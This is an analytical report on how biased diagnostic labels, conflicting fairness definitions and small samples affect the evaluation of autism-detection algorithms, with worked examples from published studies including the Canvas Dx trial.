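The model appears equally sensitive in both sexes when measured against the labels, but it actually misses 30% of autistic girls and 18% of autistic boys. The labels also make the model look less reliable when it flags a girl, because the 50 undiagnosed girls count as false alarms. A developer who tried to correct this by flagging fewer girls would widen the real gap in sensitivity.

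Scoring models against these labels can also make the worse one look better. Suppose a second model flags the same 90 diagnosed girls but only ten of the undiagnosed ones. Measured against the labels, it has the same sensitivity as the first model and a much higher positive predictive value, 90%. But it finds only half of the autistic girls, while the first model finds 70%.

*Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker, 2022) makes the same point about medical images. If the test labels have the same bias as the training labels, an unfair model may show no gap between groups, while a fair model may show one because it correctly identifies patients whom doctors missed. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) examines tools that predict reoffending but learn from arrests,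 an imperfect record of offences. It finds that even small biases in the labels could cast doubt on conclusions about whether a tool was racially biased.

Faulty labels can exaggerate a gap between groups as well as hide one. Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, trained a model to outline breast tumours on scans. They scored each outline from 0 to 1 by how well it overlapped with a reference outline. The model scored 0.040 lower for women aged 40 or under than for the oldest group (about 55 and over) when experts had drawn the reference outlines. The gap appeared to be 0.056, or 40% larger, when the reference outlines came from software, which was less accurate for younger women.

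A reference can also be too similar to the model. *False Confidence* (Juni, Feragen and Parikh, 2026) compared a model's outlines of the bones and discs in the neck with two references, using the same 76 scans. None of 63 tests found a significant difference by sex, race or age when the reference was experts' outlines. When the reference was a closely related model's outlines, 11 did, all of them for age. The age gap was smaller against the related model, but the two models agreed so closely that even a tiny difference was statistically significant.

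### Evidence from chest X-rays

The best-known evidence that medical models miss more patients in some groups comes from chest X-rays. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on each of three public collections and on all three combined, a total of 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. They measured how often each model classified an X-ray as healthy when the patient was labeled as having a disease.

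In the collection with the most detailed patient records, the model more often labeled sick patients as healthy if they were female, Black, Hispanic, under 20 or insured through Medicaid. The rate was higher for Hispanic women than for white women. Across the collections, groups with more of these missed diagnoses generally had fewer false positives, in which the model labeled a healthy patient as sick. Random errors would probably have raised both rates, so the researchers concluded that the models were selectively underdiagnosing these groups.

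The results differed in a collection from a research hospital that admits only patients with illnesses it is studying. There, the model missed disease most often in men and in patients over 80, although the result for those over 80 was based on few images.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues thought the gaps probably came from the data. Software had extracted the labels from clinical records, so the labels could include doctors' missed diagnoses. But Bernhardt and colleagues argued that the study could not establish this cause, because the groups differed in age and in the share of patients who were healthy. In one collection, 7% of white women over 40 had no recorded disease, compared with 21% of Black women under 40. A model that uses one cutoff for everyone will tend to miss a larger share of disease and raise fewer false alarms in groups where more patients are healthy, which fits both parts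 of the pattern.

Bernhardt and colleagues also objected that the test labels came from the same records as the training labels. If doctors had missed a disease in a Black woman and the model missed it too, the test would have counted the model's answer as correct. The study therefore shows that models were more likely in some groups than in others to miss disease that doctors had recorded, but not that they had learned to do this from missed diagnoses.

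*Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (Mukherjee, Shen and Liu, 2022) was a second critical reply. According to *Diagnosis* (Lee, 2022), a news report on the debate, the original researchers accepted several of the criticisms, including the one about differences in disease prevalence, but maintained that the datasets were biased and that developers must address this before clinics use the models.

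Newer models that learn from both images and text have similar gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that the rate of missed disease differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. But disease is probably more common in the older group, so the same objection applies.

### Too few girls or the wrong labels

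Researchers can isolate the effect of wrong labels by introducing the errors themselves. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) did this in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, using seven datasets on subjects ranging from income to skin disease. In some experiments they removed members of a disadvantaged group from the training data, and in others they kept everyone but changed some of the group's positive labels to negative. They left the test data unchanged.

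The table gives the resulting sensitivity gaps, in percentage points, for the two medical datasets. A larger number means the model missed more cases among women, or among people with dark skin, than in the comparison group.

| Change to the training data | Chest X-rays: women compared with men | Skin photographs: dark skin compared with light |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 1 | 9 |
| Removed 80% of the group | 3 | 11 |
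| Removed the whole group | 6 | 11 |
| Mislabelled 20% of the group's positive cases | 9 | 16 |
| Mislabelled 80% | 40 | 21 |
| Mislabelled all | 48 | 28 |

For chest X-rays, mislabelling a fifth of the women with disease increased the gap slightly more than removing all women from the training data. Ceccon and colleagues suggest that when labels are this unreliable, it may be better to leave the disadvantaged group out. At this error rate, doing so gave a smaller gap in six of eight comparisons. But most of those differences were small relative to the variation between runs, and for chest X-rays, including women still helped.

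Leaving out a group does little harm if what the model learns from everyone else also applies to that group. If autism looks different in girls, a model trained only on boys could do much worse on them than these results suggest.

The experiments show why having too few girls and having the wrong labels are separate problems. With few girls in the training data, a model's estimates for them will be imprecise. Adding more girls makes the estimates more precise, but if the labels are biased, the model still estimates a girl's probability of being diagnosed rather than her probability of being autistic. If clinicians found only half of autistic girls, a girl with a true probability of 0.7 would score about 0.35, even with a million girls in the training data.

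Adding more diagnosed girls also does not necessarily raise the share who have subtle signs. In the example of the quiet presentation, that share is only 20%, and it would be the same in a dataset of 1,000 diagnosed girls as in one of 100. If the developers took the extra girls from health records, they would also add more undiagnosed autistic girls to the controls.

Parikh and colleagues found that balancing the training data didn't remove bias in a model that outlines tumours in breast scans either. When they trained it on equal numbers of women from each age group, with the same mix of easy and hard cases, the gap in performance between age groups fell only from 0.040 to 0.036. Training on the software's faulty outlines widened the gap to 0.066. Outlining a tumour is a different task from diagnosing autism, but in both cases, including equal numbers from each group doesn't guarantee that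 the examples are equally useful.

### When a model can do better than its labels

A model doesn't have to repeat every mistake in its training data. If most children with a certain pattern of traits are labeled "autistic", the model may flag every child with that pattern, including those clinicians missed.

Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, tested this with X-rays and photographs of skin and eyes. They chose a group, such as women, and mislabelled a random 25% of its patients with disease as healthy. They then tested the models against the original labels. They repeated the experiment for 11 combinations of dataset and patient characteristic.

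The harm depended on how well a model could use the images to tell the groups apart. Models could identify a patient's sex almost perfectly from a chest X-ray, and accuracy fell mainly for the mislabelled group. In the five combinations where the groups were hardest to tell apart, including sex in photographs of the retina, accuracy did not drop significantly. The models had learned one rule for both groups, and the correct labels outweighed the wrong ones. With more wrong labels, a shared rule could make the model less accurate for everyone, and comparing the groups would not reveal the problem.

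The same thing can happen in the example where clinicians find 80% of autistic boys and 50% of autistic girls. Suppose that for every girl with a given set of traits there are two boys with the same traits and the same true probability of autism. A model that can't distinguish girls from boys will behave as if clinicians had found 70% of both. A girl with a true probability of 0.9 scores 0.63 instead of 0.45, so a cutoff of 0.5 flags her.

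The model now misses some boys it previously flagged, because the true probability of autism a boy needs to be flagged rises from 0.625 to about 0.71. The boy and girl with a true probability of 0.7 now both score 0.49, so the model misses both.

Deleting the sex field may not be enough. Ceccon and colleagues found that wrong labels did the most harm in datasets where other information revealed a person's group, and that removing the most revealing information reduced the harm. Written records can have the same problem. *A Data-Centric Approach to Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias* (2025) describes a model for detecting anxiety from children's clinical notes. Girls were among the underdiagnosed groups. Neutralising biased terms and balancing how much information the notes contained reduced the model's diagnostic bias by up to a third.

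Jones and colleagues introduced labelling errors at random, so their results are less encouraging if the missed girls have a distinct profile. If clinicians recognise subtle signs in boys but not in girls, a model that can't tell the sexes apart could apply what it learns from the boys to the girls. If clinicians overlook subtle signs in both, the data will contain too few correct labels for the model to learn from.

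Only evidence from outside the labels can show that a model has outperformed them. In *Detecting Uncoded Self-Harm in Veterans’ Electronic Health Records* (2026), four experts reviewed the charts of 97 American veterans whose records had no code for self-harm. The sample covered almost the whole range of the model's predicted probabilities, so the experts could check low scores as well as high ones. *Fair positive unlabeled learning for predicting undiagnosed Alzheimer’s disease* describes a check that used patients' genetic data. No genetic marker can confirm autism, so a comparable test would need experts to examine undiagnosed children, including some whom the model had classified as not autistic.

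### How a model can change the next dataset

Once clinics use a model, its mistakes can affect the data that developers use to train the next one. Chang and colleagues describe this feedback loop. When doctors test one group too rarely, the dataset counts that group's untested patients as healthy. A model trained on the dataset then underestimates the group's risk, so doctors who follow the model keep testing the group too rarely. The researchers did not simulate repeated rounds of this process, so they don't show how quickly the data would get worse.

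Suppose a clinic serves an area with 100 autistic girls and would normally diagnose 50 of them. It starts using a model to decide which referred girls to assess, and the model wrongly clears 10% of those 50. The clinic now diagnoses 45 and records the other five as not autistic. If developers retrain the model on each new set of records, and each version wrongly clears another 10% of the girls who would still have been diagnosed, about 36 will get a diagnosis after three rounds.

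The loop can also help the girls if the clinic uses the model to find extra children to assess, rather than to turn away children who already have a referral. Suppose the model flags ten of the 50 girls whom clinicians would otherwise have missed. If specialists recognise their autism, 60 girls will have a diagnosis, and the next dataset will include ten more girls of the kind previously missing. But if the specialists overlook the same subtle signs as before, they will record the girls as assessed and not autistic, which would give developers even more reason to trust the wrong label.

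## What fairness tests of autism algorithms have found

Researchers test an algorithm for fairness by comparing its errors in different groups of children. The result depends on how they define fairness, and the usual definitions conflict when autism is more common in one group than in another. The result also depends on the reference standard, because if that standard is clinicians' past diagnoses, an algorithm that misses the same girls the clinicians missed can pass every test.

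### Definitions that conflict

An algorithm has equal accuracy if it classifies the same share of children correctly in each group. It satisfies equalized odds if its sensitivity and specificity are the same in each group. It satisfies predictive parity if its positive predictive value is the same, so that a flagged girl is as likely to be autistic as a flagged boy. Some researchers also compare negative predictive values.

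Suppose a clinic sees 100 boys, 40 of them autistic, and 100 girls, 20 of them autistic. A test has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in both sexes.

| | Boys | Girls |
|---|---:|---:|
| Autistic children the test flags | 32 of 40 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Non-autistic children it clears | 54 of 60 (90%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Children it classifies correctly | 86 of 100 (86%) | 88 of 100 (88%) |
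| Flagged children who are autistic | 32 of 38 (84%) | 16 of 24 (67%) |
| Cleared children who are not autistic | 54 of 62 (87%) | 72 of 76 (95%) |

The test satisfies equalized odds but not predictive parity, since a third of the flagged girls are not autistic, compared with a sixth of the flagged boys. For 84% of the flagged girls to be autistic, as with the boys, the test would have to flag the same 16 autistic girls but only three others instead of eight. Its specificity would then be 96% for girls and 90% for boys, which violates equalized odds. In practice, a developer would probably raise the cutoff for girls, and the test would then also miss more autistic girls.

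The conflict follows from the arithmetic. If p is the share of a group that is autistic, then

PPV / (1 − PPV) = [sensitivity / (1 − specificity)] × [p / (1 − p)].

Equalized odds makes the first bracket the same for both groups. If p differs, the positive predictive values must differ too, unless the test never produces false positives.

Equal accuracy is a weaker guide to fairness because accuracy counts missed cases and false positives together. An algorithm that misses ten autistic girls is as accurate as one that wrongly flags ten boys, if the groups are the same size and neither algorithm makes other errors.

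Which definition of fairness matters most depends on the consequences of a mistake. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) tests a model that looks for depression in health records. The paper focuses on sensitivity because doctors often detect less disease in some groups, and because the benefit of a diagnosis often outweighs the harm. It treats predictive values as less comparable because depression was not equally common in the groups.

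Definitions of fairness can give opposite results for the same algorithm, as they do for SenseToKnow, a tablet app that films toddlers' reactions and analyses their behaviour. According to *Early detection of autism using digital behavioral phenotyping* (2023), the app wrongly flagged 13 of the 28 Black toddlers whom the study classed as neurotypical (46%), compared with 44 of 255 white toddlers (17%). A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, and it means the app did worse for Black toddlers by equalized odds. The app did better for them by positive predictive value, since 44% of the Black toddlers it flagged were autistic, compared with 30% of the white toddlers it flagged. This is because autism was more common among the Black toddlers in the study (11 of 39) than among the white toddlers (23 of 278).

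### An algorithm for toddlers in early intervention

*Developing an integrated algorithm to support autism diagnostic decisions* (Kaat, Campagna and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed recent fairness test. The study included 639 toddlers, aged two and a half on average, who were already in Illinois's early intervention programme for young children with developmental delays. About 30% of the toddlers were girls, and nearly a third were Black. Experts judged 80.4% of the children autistic.

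The assessment took place by video. In one appointment, a clinician interviewed the parent using the Toddler Autism Symptom Interview (TASI). In another, a clinician used the TELE-ASD-PEDS, coaching the parent through eight activities with the child and then scoring seven behaviours. Parents and the child's usual therapists also answered 18 yes-or-no questions about autistic traits.

The researchers combined these measures using elastic net regression, which weights many overlapping items and drops those that add little. They first turned each questionnaire into a probability of autism, then combined these probabilities with the interview and observation scores. They removed the item on rituals and insistence on sameness because the toddlers who showed these behaviors were less likely to be diagnosed with autism, even though the behaviors are among the criteria for autism.

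The algorithm was fitted to 426 children and tested on the other 213. It had a reported sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 84% when children with a probability above 0.75 were counted as likely autistic.

The reference standard was the judgement of a psychologist, a developmental therapist and a speech-language pathologist. These experts assessed every child, so no child was counted as "not autistic" merely for lack of an assessment. But the experts worked from recordings of the same interview and observation, along with the questionnaires, so the test couldn't reveal subtle signs that both they and the algorithm missed.

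The researchers treated a difference of more than about ten percentage points in sensitivity or specificity as unfair. The table shows the larger of the two differences for each comparison, in percentage points. It also shows the results for the interview and the observation scored separately with their original cutoffs.

| Groups compared | Algorithm | Observation alone | Interview alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
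| Girls and boys | 25.0 | 16.0 | 1.7 |
| Black and white children | 10.0 | 12.5 | 2.8 |
| Children of other races and white children | 17.7 | 33.3 | 55.6 |
| Hispanic and non-Hispanic children | 11.3 | 20.0 | 25.0 |
| Parents with and without a prior concern about autism | 16.4 | 27.1 | 40.5 |
| Children with and without a cognitive delay | 20.0 | 24.4 | 46.2 |

Kaat and colleagues concluded that the algorithm failed this fairness criterion in every comparison. False positives were more common among boys, white children, children whose parents had already suspected autism and children without a cognitive delay. The researchers thought this might mean that the algorithm underdiagnoses the other groups.

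### Did the algorithm miss more girls?

A false positive is a mistake about a child who is not autistic, so a shortage of them among girls doesn't show that the algorithm misses autistic girls. The paper gives gaps between groups rather than the number of children behind them, but the following counts reproduce all the published gaps for sex, cognition and parents' concern:

| Children in the test | Autistic children missed | Non-autistic children flagged |
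|---|---:|---:|
| Boys | 16 of 121 (13%) | 7 of 28 (25%) |
| Girls | 5 of 51 (10%) | 0 of 13 (0%) |
| Without a cognitive delay | 14 of 55 (25%) | 7 of 35 (20%) |
| With a cognitive delay | 7 of 117 (6%) | 0 of 6 (0%) |
| Parents had a prior concern | 15 of 140 (11%) | 6 of 26 (23%) |
| Parents had no prior concern | 6 of 32 (19%) | 1 of 15 (7%) |

The counts give an overall sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 83%, slightly below the published figures, so they may be off by a few children. Even so, they don't indicate that the algorithm underdiagnosed girls, because it missed a slightly smaller share of autistic girls than of autistic boys. If it had simply been stricter with girls, it would have raised fewer false alarms about them but also missed more autistic girls.

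The 25-point gap between the sexes comes entirely from seven boys. Only 41 of the 213 children in the test were not autistic, and 13 of those were girls. If the algorithm had picked seven of the 41 at random, all seven would have been boys about 5% of the time.

The algorithm had a larger problem with autistic children who had no cognitive delay, missing a quarter of them, compared with 6% of those with a delay. It may also miss autism more often in children whose parents had not suspected it, though that group included only 32 autistic children. Clinicians, too, are thought to overlook autism more easily in children of average intelligence.

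Kaat and colleagues describe the result for cognition the other way round, with more false negatives among children who had a delay. They are referring to negative predictive value. The algorithm cleared only 13 children with a delay, of whom seven were autistic (54%), and 42 without a delay, of whom 14 were autistic (33%). Clearing a child with a delay was therefore more often wrong, but mostly because 95% of all the children with a delay were autistic.

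There is less evidence on race. The algorithm wrongly flagged only one Black child. The table gives the larger of the two differences, so the algorithm's sensitivity for Black and white children differed by at most ten points. A gap of that size would still matter, but the study was too small to establish whether there was one. The results for children of other races are even less certain because the researchers had to combine several small groups.

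Kaat and colleagues also argue that the algorithm only carried over bias from the original interview and observation. This is plausible for most comparisons, because the algorithm's gaps were smaller than those of at least one original measure, but it is doubtful for sex, where the algorithm's gap was larger than both measures' gaps. The main type of error also changed. With their original cutoffs, the interview and the observation mostly flagged too many children, while the algorithm mostly missed autistic ones.

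### A questionnaire model in two populations

A model can also fail because the autistic children in its training data differ from those it is later used to assess. *Clinical correlates of errors in machine-learning diagnostic model of autism spectrum disorder* (2025) examined this in Taiwan, using answers to the SRS, the questionnaire on autistic traits. The researchers trained models on a clinical cohort of 1,203 autistic and 1,182 non-autistic participants and a community cohort of 35 autistic and 3,297 non-autistic participants.

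Each model worked well in its own population.

| Trained on | Tested on | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Clinical cohort | Clinical cohort | 91–95% | 93–94% |
| Community cohort | Community cohort | 91–100% | 89–96% |
| Community cohort | Clinical cohort | 65% | 95% |

When the researchers applied the community model to the clinical cohort, it missed about 420 of the 1,203 autistic participants. One possible reason is that only about 1% of the community cohort was autistic, and a model trained where autism is so rare tends to flag people only on strong evidence. Another is that 35 autistic people are too few for a model to learn the many forms autism can take. With so few, sensitivities of 91% and 100% differ by only three people.

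Models with high accuracy in the community cohort also raised many false alarms. A model with 96% specificity would still wrongly flag about 130 of the 3,297 non-autistic participants, or nearly four false alarms for every autistic person in the cohort.

The non-autistic people whom each model flagged as autistic had more behavioural symptoms than average and more often had ADHD, which suggests that the models partly detected general difficulties. The autistic people they missed tended to have fewer behavioural symptoms. Those whom the community model missed also had higher IQs, fewer social and attention problems, and more aggressive behaviour. The researchers also checked whether errors were related to sex, but they don't list sex among the associations in the abstract.

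The reference standard here was each cohort's own classification of participants as autistic or non-autistic, so some of the "false positives" could be undiagnosed autistic people. ADHD is at least as likely an explanation.

### Health records

Researchers usually test health-record models against diagnoses that clinicians record later, so these tests can't show how many undiagnosed autistic children a model misses. Measured this way, several large models do about as well for girls as for boys. *Predicting autism traits from baby wellness records* (2024) used records of check-ups in the first two years of life for 12,846 autistic and 591,989 non-autistic children. The model identified 63% of the autistic boys and 66% of the autistic girls.

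*Early Prediction of Autistic Spectrum Disorder Using Developmental Surveillance Data* tested an Israeli model at age two. Each group had its own cutoff, set to give 95% specificity. The model detected 47.7% of autistic girls and 42.5% of autistic boys, and 43.2% of autistic Arab children and 46.0% of autistic Jewish children. Either difference could be due to chance.

These results depend on using a separate cutoff for each group. With one cutoff for everyone, the model's sensitivity fell for girls and Arab children, because autism was less common among them in the records. The researchers therefore recommend separate cutoffs.

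Other researchers have tried to adjust predictive values for differences in how common autism is. *Predictive Value of Early Autism Detection Models* used health records from before a child's first birthday and followed children to age eight. The researchers compared the average positive predictive value by sex, race and ethnicity, and also divided each group's value by the share of that group with a diagnosis. The ratio measures how much better the model does than guessing, and is easier to compare between groups.

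Findings on racial bias are mixed. The Transmitter's *deep learning model may accurately predict autism diagnosis* describes a model whose accuracy did not differ by race or ethnicity. It correctly identified about 82% of autistic children just after their second birthday. The review *Harnessing artificial intelligence for pediatric health* lists a study by Angell and colleagues that found significant fairness problems in models trained on the records of 70,803 autistic and 212,409 other children. Both findings may hold, because a model can be equally accurate in two groups and still make different kinds of error in each.

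The age at which records end can also create bias. If they end at eight, a girl diagnosed at 12 counts as not autistic. *Limitations of Binary Classification for Long-Horizon Diagnosis Prediction* (2025) recommends models that estimate the chance of a diagnosis in each period of a child's life, which lets them distinguish a late diagnosis from none. This can reduce sex bias that comes from the timing of diagnosis. The researchers say that if clinicians are also less likely ever to diagnose girls, no choice of model will fix that, and assessment itself has to change.

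Wu, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Using mixture cure models to address algorithmic bias in diagnostic timing*, studied the same problem with a method that estimates whether a child will ever be diagnosed separately from when. They tested it in simulations and on children born in 2014 and insured by Medicaid in North Carolina. They followed the children until 2023, when the oldest were about nine. If girls in North Carolina are diagnosed as late as those in Sweden, many of their diagnoses had yet to be made when follow-up ended.

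### Brain scans

Sex bias is harder to test for in brain-scan studies because they include so few girls and women. In *Identification of critical brain regions for autism diagnosis from fMRI data*, Vidya, Gupta and colleagues (2025) report an accuracy of 98.2% on 884 people from the first ABIDE release, measured against the diagnosis each laboratory had supplied, usually confirmed with the ADOS. The sample was 85.2% male, which leaves about 131 females, most of them controls. The paper does not give accuracy by sex, but Vidya and colleagues warn that the model may be less sensitive to autism in females.

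If the reported accuracy of 98.2% is right, the model made about 16 errors. At ABIDE's usual sex ratio, about 50 of the autistic participants would be female, so the model could have missed up to a third of them and still been that accurate.

The headline accuracy figure may be too high. *A Framework for Comparison and Interpretation of Machine Learning Classifiers* trained five kinds of model on the same collection, kept the test participants strictly separate, and reported accuracies from 58% to 72%. The difference may come from how Vidya and colleagues reduced 6,670 measures of brain connection to the 1,000 that best distinguished autistic people from controls. They describe this step before describing the split into training and test groups. If they used everyone's diagnosis to choose the measures, information about the test participants leaked into the model. They also note that earlier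 models without such a step reached at most 66.8% accuracy.

Even a study designed around fairness may not test for sex bias. *NeuroLIP* (2025) trained a model on brain scans and short written descriptions of each person, using a method meant to keep sensitive characteristics from influencing its answers. The sensitive characteristic was sex for scans of people with ADHD, but for ABIDE it was the version of the SRS that a participant had completed. The ABIDE test may show whether the model relies on differences between questionnaires, but not whether it works as well for girls as for boys.

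*Sex Differences in Functional Gradients and Dynamic Functional Connectivity in Preschool‐Aged Children* trained separate models for girls and boys to distinguish autistic preschoolers from typically developing ones. The most useful feature for girls was in a brain region that controls movement, while the most useful one for boys was in a network involved in attention. A model trained mostly on boys could therefore rely on a feature that is less useful for identifying autism in girls. However, all the autistic girls in the study already had a diagnosis.

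Nguyen and Islam (2026), in *Advancing Fairness and Explainability in AI for Autism Diagnosis*, tested for gender differences in a model that combined brain scans with behavioural data. They found that using a separate cutoff for each gender significantly reduced the disparities without lowering accuracy. They judged the cutoffs against the dataset's existing labels.

Tests on other kinds of recording run into the same shortage of girls:

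- *Spectral Analysis of Light-Adapted Electroretinograms in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* tried to detect autism from the eye's electrical response to flashes of light. Given a random autistic person and a random control, the best model for males ranked them correctly 93% of the time, and the best model for females 77%.
- *The Noor Project*, which used speech, tested for equalized odds with data that had four males for every female.
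- *Ensemble Modeling of Multiple Physical Indicators to Dynamically Phenotype Autism Spectrum Disorder* compared errors by age and gender in models that analysed videos of eyes and faces. The researchers warn that their estimates for girls are unstable because they had so few.

### Language models

People increasingly describe their symptoms to a chatbot before they see a doctor, so bias in language models could affect who seeks an assessment. The closest tests of this bias concern conditions other than autism. They use written descriptions instead of patients, as Golson and colleagues did when they tested school psychologists.

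*Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (2026) gave ten configurations of language models ambiguous descriptions of patients, varying the patient's stated race, sex and income while keeping the clinical details the same. The models diagnosed anorexia in 46.4% of cases when the patient was Asian, 25.4% when white, 15.6% when Black and 7.4% when Latino or Latina. They diagnosed depression in 71% of cases when the patient was Latino or Latina, compared with 24.8% when white.

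This design can detect bias without a reference standard because the researchers compared the models' answers with each other rather than with a clinician's record. But it can't show which answers were correct, and an ambiguous description leaves more room for stereotypes to affect a model's answer than a detailed record would.

The direction of the bias is hard to predict from stereotypes. The models diagnosed anorexia less often in female patients (17.5%) than in male patients (29.8%), although most people with an anorexia diagnosis are female. A developer who assumed that a model would copy existing sex ratios would have corrected for bias in the wrong direction.

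The way a prompt conveys gender can also change the result. *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis* (2026) tested which gender OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, associated with three types of ADHD. The answers generally shifted towards women and girls when the prompts used explicitly gendered words, and were less lopsided when first names were the only clue. An audit that used only one kind of wording would have been misleading.

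That study did need a reference standard, and used clinical estimates of the sex ratio for each type of ADHD. If doctors underdiagnose ADHD in girls, a model with the same bias would appear fair.

### How often researchers report results by group

Most developers don't publish enough to show whether their tool works equally well for everyone. *Artificial-intelligence–based developmental screening for pre-school children (ages 3–6)* (Arslan and Gül, 2026) reviewed 16 studies of screening tools for children up to the age of six, all for autism. Two studies reported accuracy by sex, and one of them also reported it by race and ethnicity. None reported it by family income or language.

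*Mapping the Landscape of ASD-AI* reports a higher figure, with formal fairness audits in 40% of the 45 studies it reviewed, or about 18. The reviews used different inclusion criteria. Arslan and Gül excluded studies that only tried out methods on existing datasets, and such studies can include a formal audit without testing a tool on the children it is meant for. Han, Weng and Xu (2026), in *Artificial intelligence, autism care, and health equity*, found so little autism-specific evidence that they drew partly on fairness research from other areas of medicine.

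Arslan and Gül credit only one tool, SenseToKnow, with stable performance across sex, race and ethnicity, although the app had far more false alarms among Black toddlers than white ones. Han and colleagues also cite it as evidence that equitable performance is achievable, because its sensitivity was similar across groups. It found 10 of 11 autistic Black toddlers and 19 of 23 autistic white toddlers. Its sensitivity and specificity were close between the sexes, at 91% and 84% for girls and 87% and 78% for boys. But only 11 of the girls were autistic, so missing two more of them would have lowered the sensitivity for girls to 73%.

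## Devices tested on children without a diagnosis

The argument that models repeat clinicians' mistakes is weakest when developers don't rely on past diagnoses. To test Canvas Dx, EarliPoint and SenseToKnow, researchers recruited young children who were the right age or whom somebody was worried about, and specialists then made new diagnoses. A girl whose doctor had overlooked her autism can still count as autistic in such a test.

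A company can train a device on old diagnoses and test it on new ones. Testing doesn't change what the device learned from the old diagnoses, so the training data and the test data need to be examined separately.

### How Canvas Dx works

Canvas Dx is a prescription program from the Californian company Cognoa that helps doctors diagnose autism in children aged 18 months to six years. In June 2021 it became the first such device authorised by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medicines and medical devices. It has three inputs:

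- A parent answers 18 or 21 questions in a phone app, depending on the child's age.
- The parent uploads two short home videos, and a trained analyst watches them and answers 28 or 33 questions.
- A doctor sees the child and answers 13 or 15 questions.

An algorithm built from decision trees turns the answers into a score between 1 and 6, according to the FDA summary reproduced by Innolitics, a website that republishes device filings. The output is "positive for autism" if the score is above an upper threshold, "negative" if it is below a lower threshold, and no result if it is in between.

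People, rather than the software, interpret the videos. Each answer is a person's judgement of the child's behaviour, so expectations about girls can influence all three inputs.

### The trial behind its authorisation

*Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based medical device for diagnosis of autism* (Megerian, Dey and colleagues, 2022) reports the trial that Cognoa submitted to the FDA. The researchers, several of whom worked for Cognoa, recruited children at 14 sites in six states. A parent or health professional had to be concerned about the child's development, the family had to speak English at home, and the parent needed a smartphone. Children with an existing autism diagnosis, epilepsy or certain genetic conditions could not take part.

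Only 425 of the 711 children who enrolled finished, partly because the COVID-19 pandemic closed nine of the sites. A specialist assessed each child in person. A second specialist, without knowing the first one's conclusion, studied the child's history and a video of the assessment. The two disagreed about 21% of the children, and a third specialist decided those cases.

| Canvas Dx output | Autistic | Not autistic | Total |
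|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Positive | 63 | 15 | 78 |
| Negative | 1 | 56 | 57 |
| No result | 58 | 232 | 290 |
| Total | 122 | 303 | 425 |

The positive predictive value was 81% and the negative predictive value was 98%. The test was demanding because 263 of the children had a developmental or behavioural condition other than autism, and only 40 had no such condition. All 15 false positives were among the 263.

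Canvas Dx gave no result for 68% of the children, including 58 of the 122 autistic children. Its published sensitivity of 98% covers only the autistic children who got a result, but it identified 52% of all the autistic children. Doctors are supposed to investigate further when a child gets no result, so these children have not been wrongly cleared, but their families may still have to wait for a specialist.

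The autistic children for whom the device gave no result were not necessarily the hardest to diagnose. The first specialist was completely certain of the diagnosis for 64% of them and 71% of the autistic children the device flagged, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Canvas Dx in girls and boys

Megerian and colleagues reported no difference in performance by sex, but the trial was not large enough to compare the sexes reliably. These are the published figures, with 95% intervals for the positive predictive value:

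| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---:|---:|
| Children in the trial | 154 | 271 |
| No result | 109 (71%) | 181 (67%) |
| Autistic children flagged, of those with a result | 12 of 13 (92%) | 51 of 51 (100%) |
| Non-autistic children cleared, of those with a result | 24 of 32 (75%) | 32 of 39 (82%) |
| Flagged children who were autistic | 12 of 20 (60%; 36–81%) | 51 of 58 (88%; 77–95%) |

The researchers based their conclusion on whether the intervals for girls and boys overlapped. This test can miss a real difference, because two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the 15 false positives had fallen at random among the 78 flagged children, eight or more would have been girls only about 1% of the time. But the researchers compared many groups on several measures, so one result this unusual is less surprising than it would be from a single comparison.

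Most of the gap is probably because autism was rarer among the girls. Of the children who got a result, 29% of the girls and 57% of the boys were autistic. If the device had been as accurate for girls as for boys, its positive predictive value for girls would still have been only about 69%. Even so, parents have reason to be less confident in a positive result for a daughter than for a son. The 60% for girls is also below the 65% minimum that Cognoa and the FDA had agreed on for the trial as a whole.

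For five of the 15 false positives, one specialist judged the child autistic and the other two disagreed. If four of those five were girls and were in fact autistic, the positive predictive value for girls would rise to 80%.

The published table also doesn't divide the 58 autistic children without a result by sex, so readers can't calculate what share of all autistic girls the device found. If 12 of the 58 were girls, it found 48% of autistic girls and 53% of autistic boys. If 30 were girls, it found 28% of autistic girls and 65% of autistic boys. A device whose results are almost always correct can still help autistic children of one sex much less if it gives them a result less often.

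### Canvas Dx by race and ethnicity

The results by race don't suggest that Canvas Dx misses autistic Black children. Among children who got a result, it flagged all 19 Black children who were autistic and 1 of the 8 who were not. Among white children, it flagged 27 of the 28 who were autistic and 10 of the 47 who were not. Among Hispanic children, it flagged all 14 who were autistic and 5 of the 15 who were not.

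However, only 27 Black children got a result. The device correctly identified all 19 who were autistic, but with so few children, its true sensitivity could be as low as 82%. About 70% of the Black children who got a result were autistic, compared with 37% of the white children. If doctors and parents raise concerns about Black children only when the signs are obvious, autism may have been easier for the device to detect in them.

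The FDA's rules for this type of device require companies to report sensitivity, specificity, and positive and negative predictive values. The text of the rules reproduced by Innolitics doesn't mention separate results by sex or race.

### What Canvas Dx learned from

Cognoa has published much less about its training data than about its trial. Megerian and colleagues describe records of thousands of children of both sexes, with a range of conditions, but do not give the number of girls or the racial mix. Clinicians had diagnosed some of the children with autism and used standardised tools to confirm that the others were not autistic. This is safer than labelling every undiagnosed child "not autistic", but any bias in the tools could still have affected the labels.

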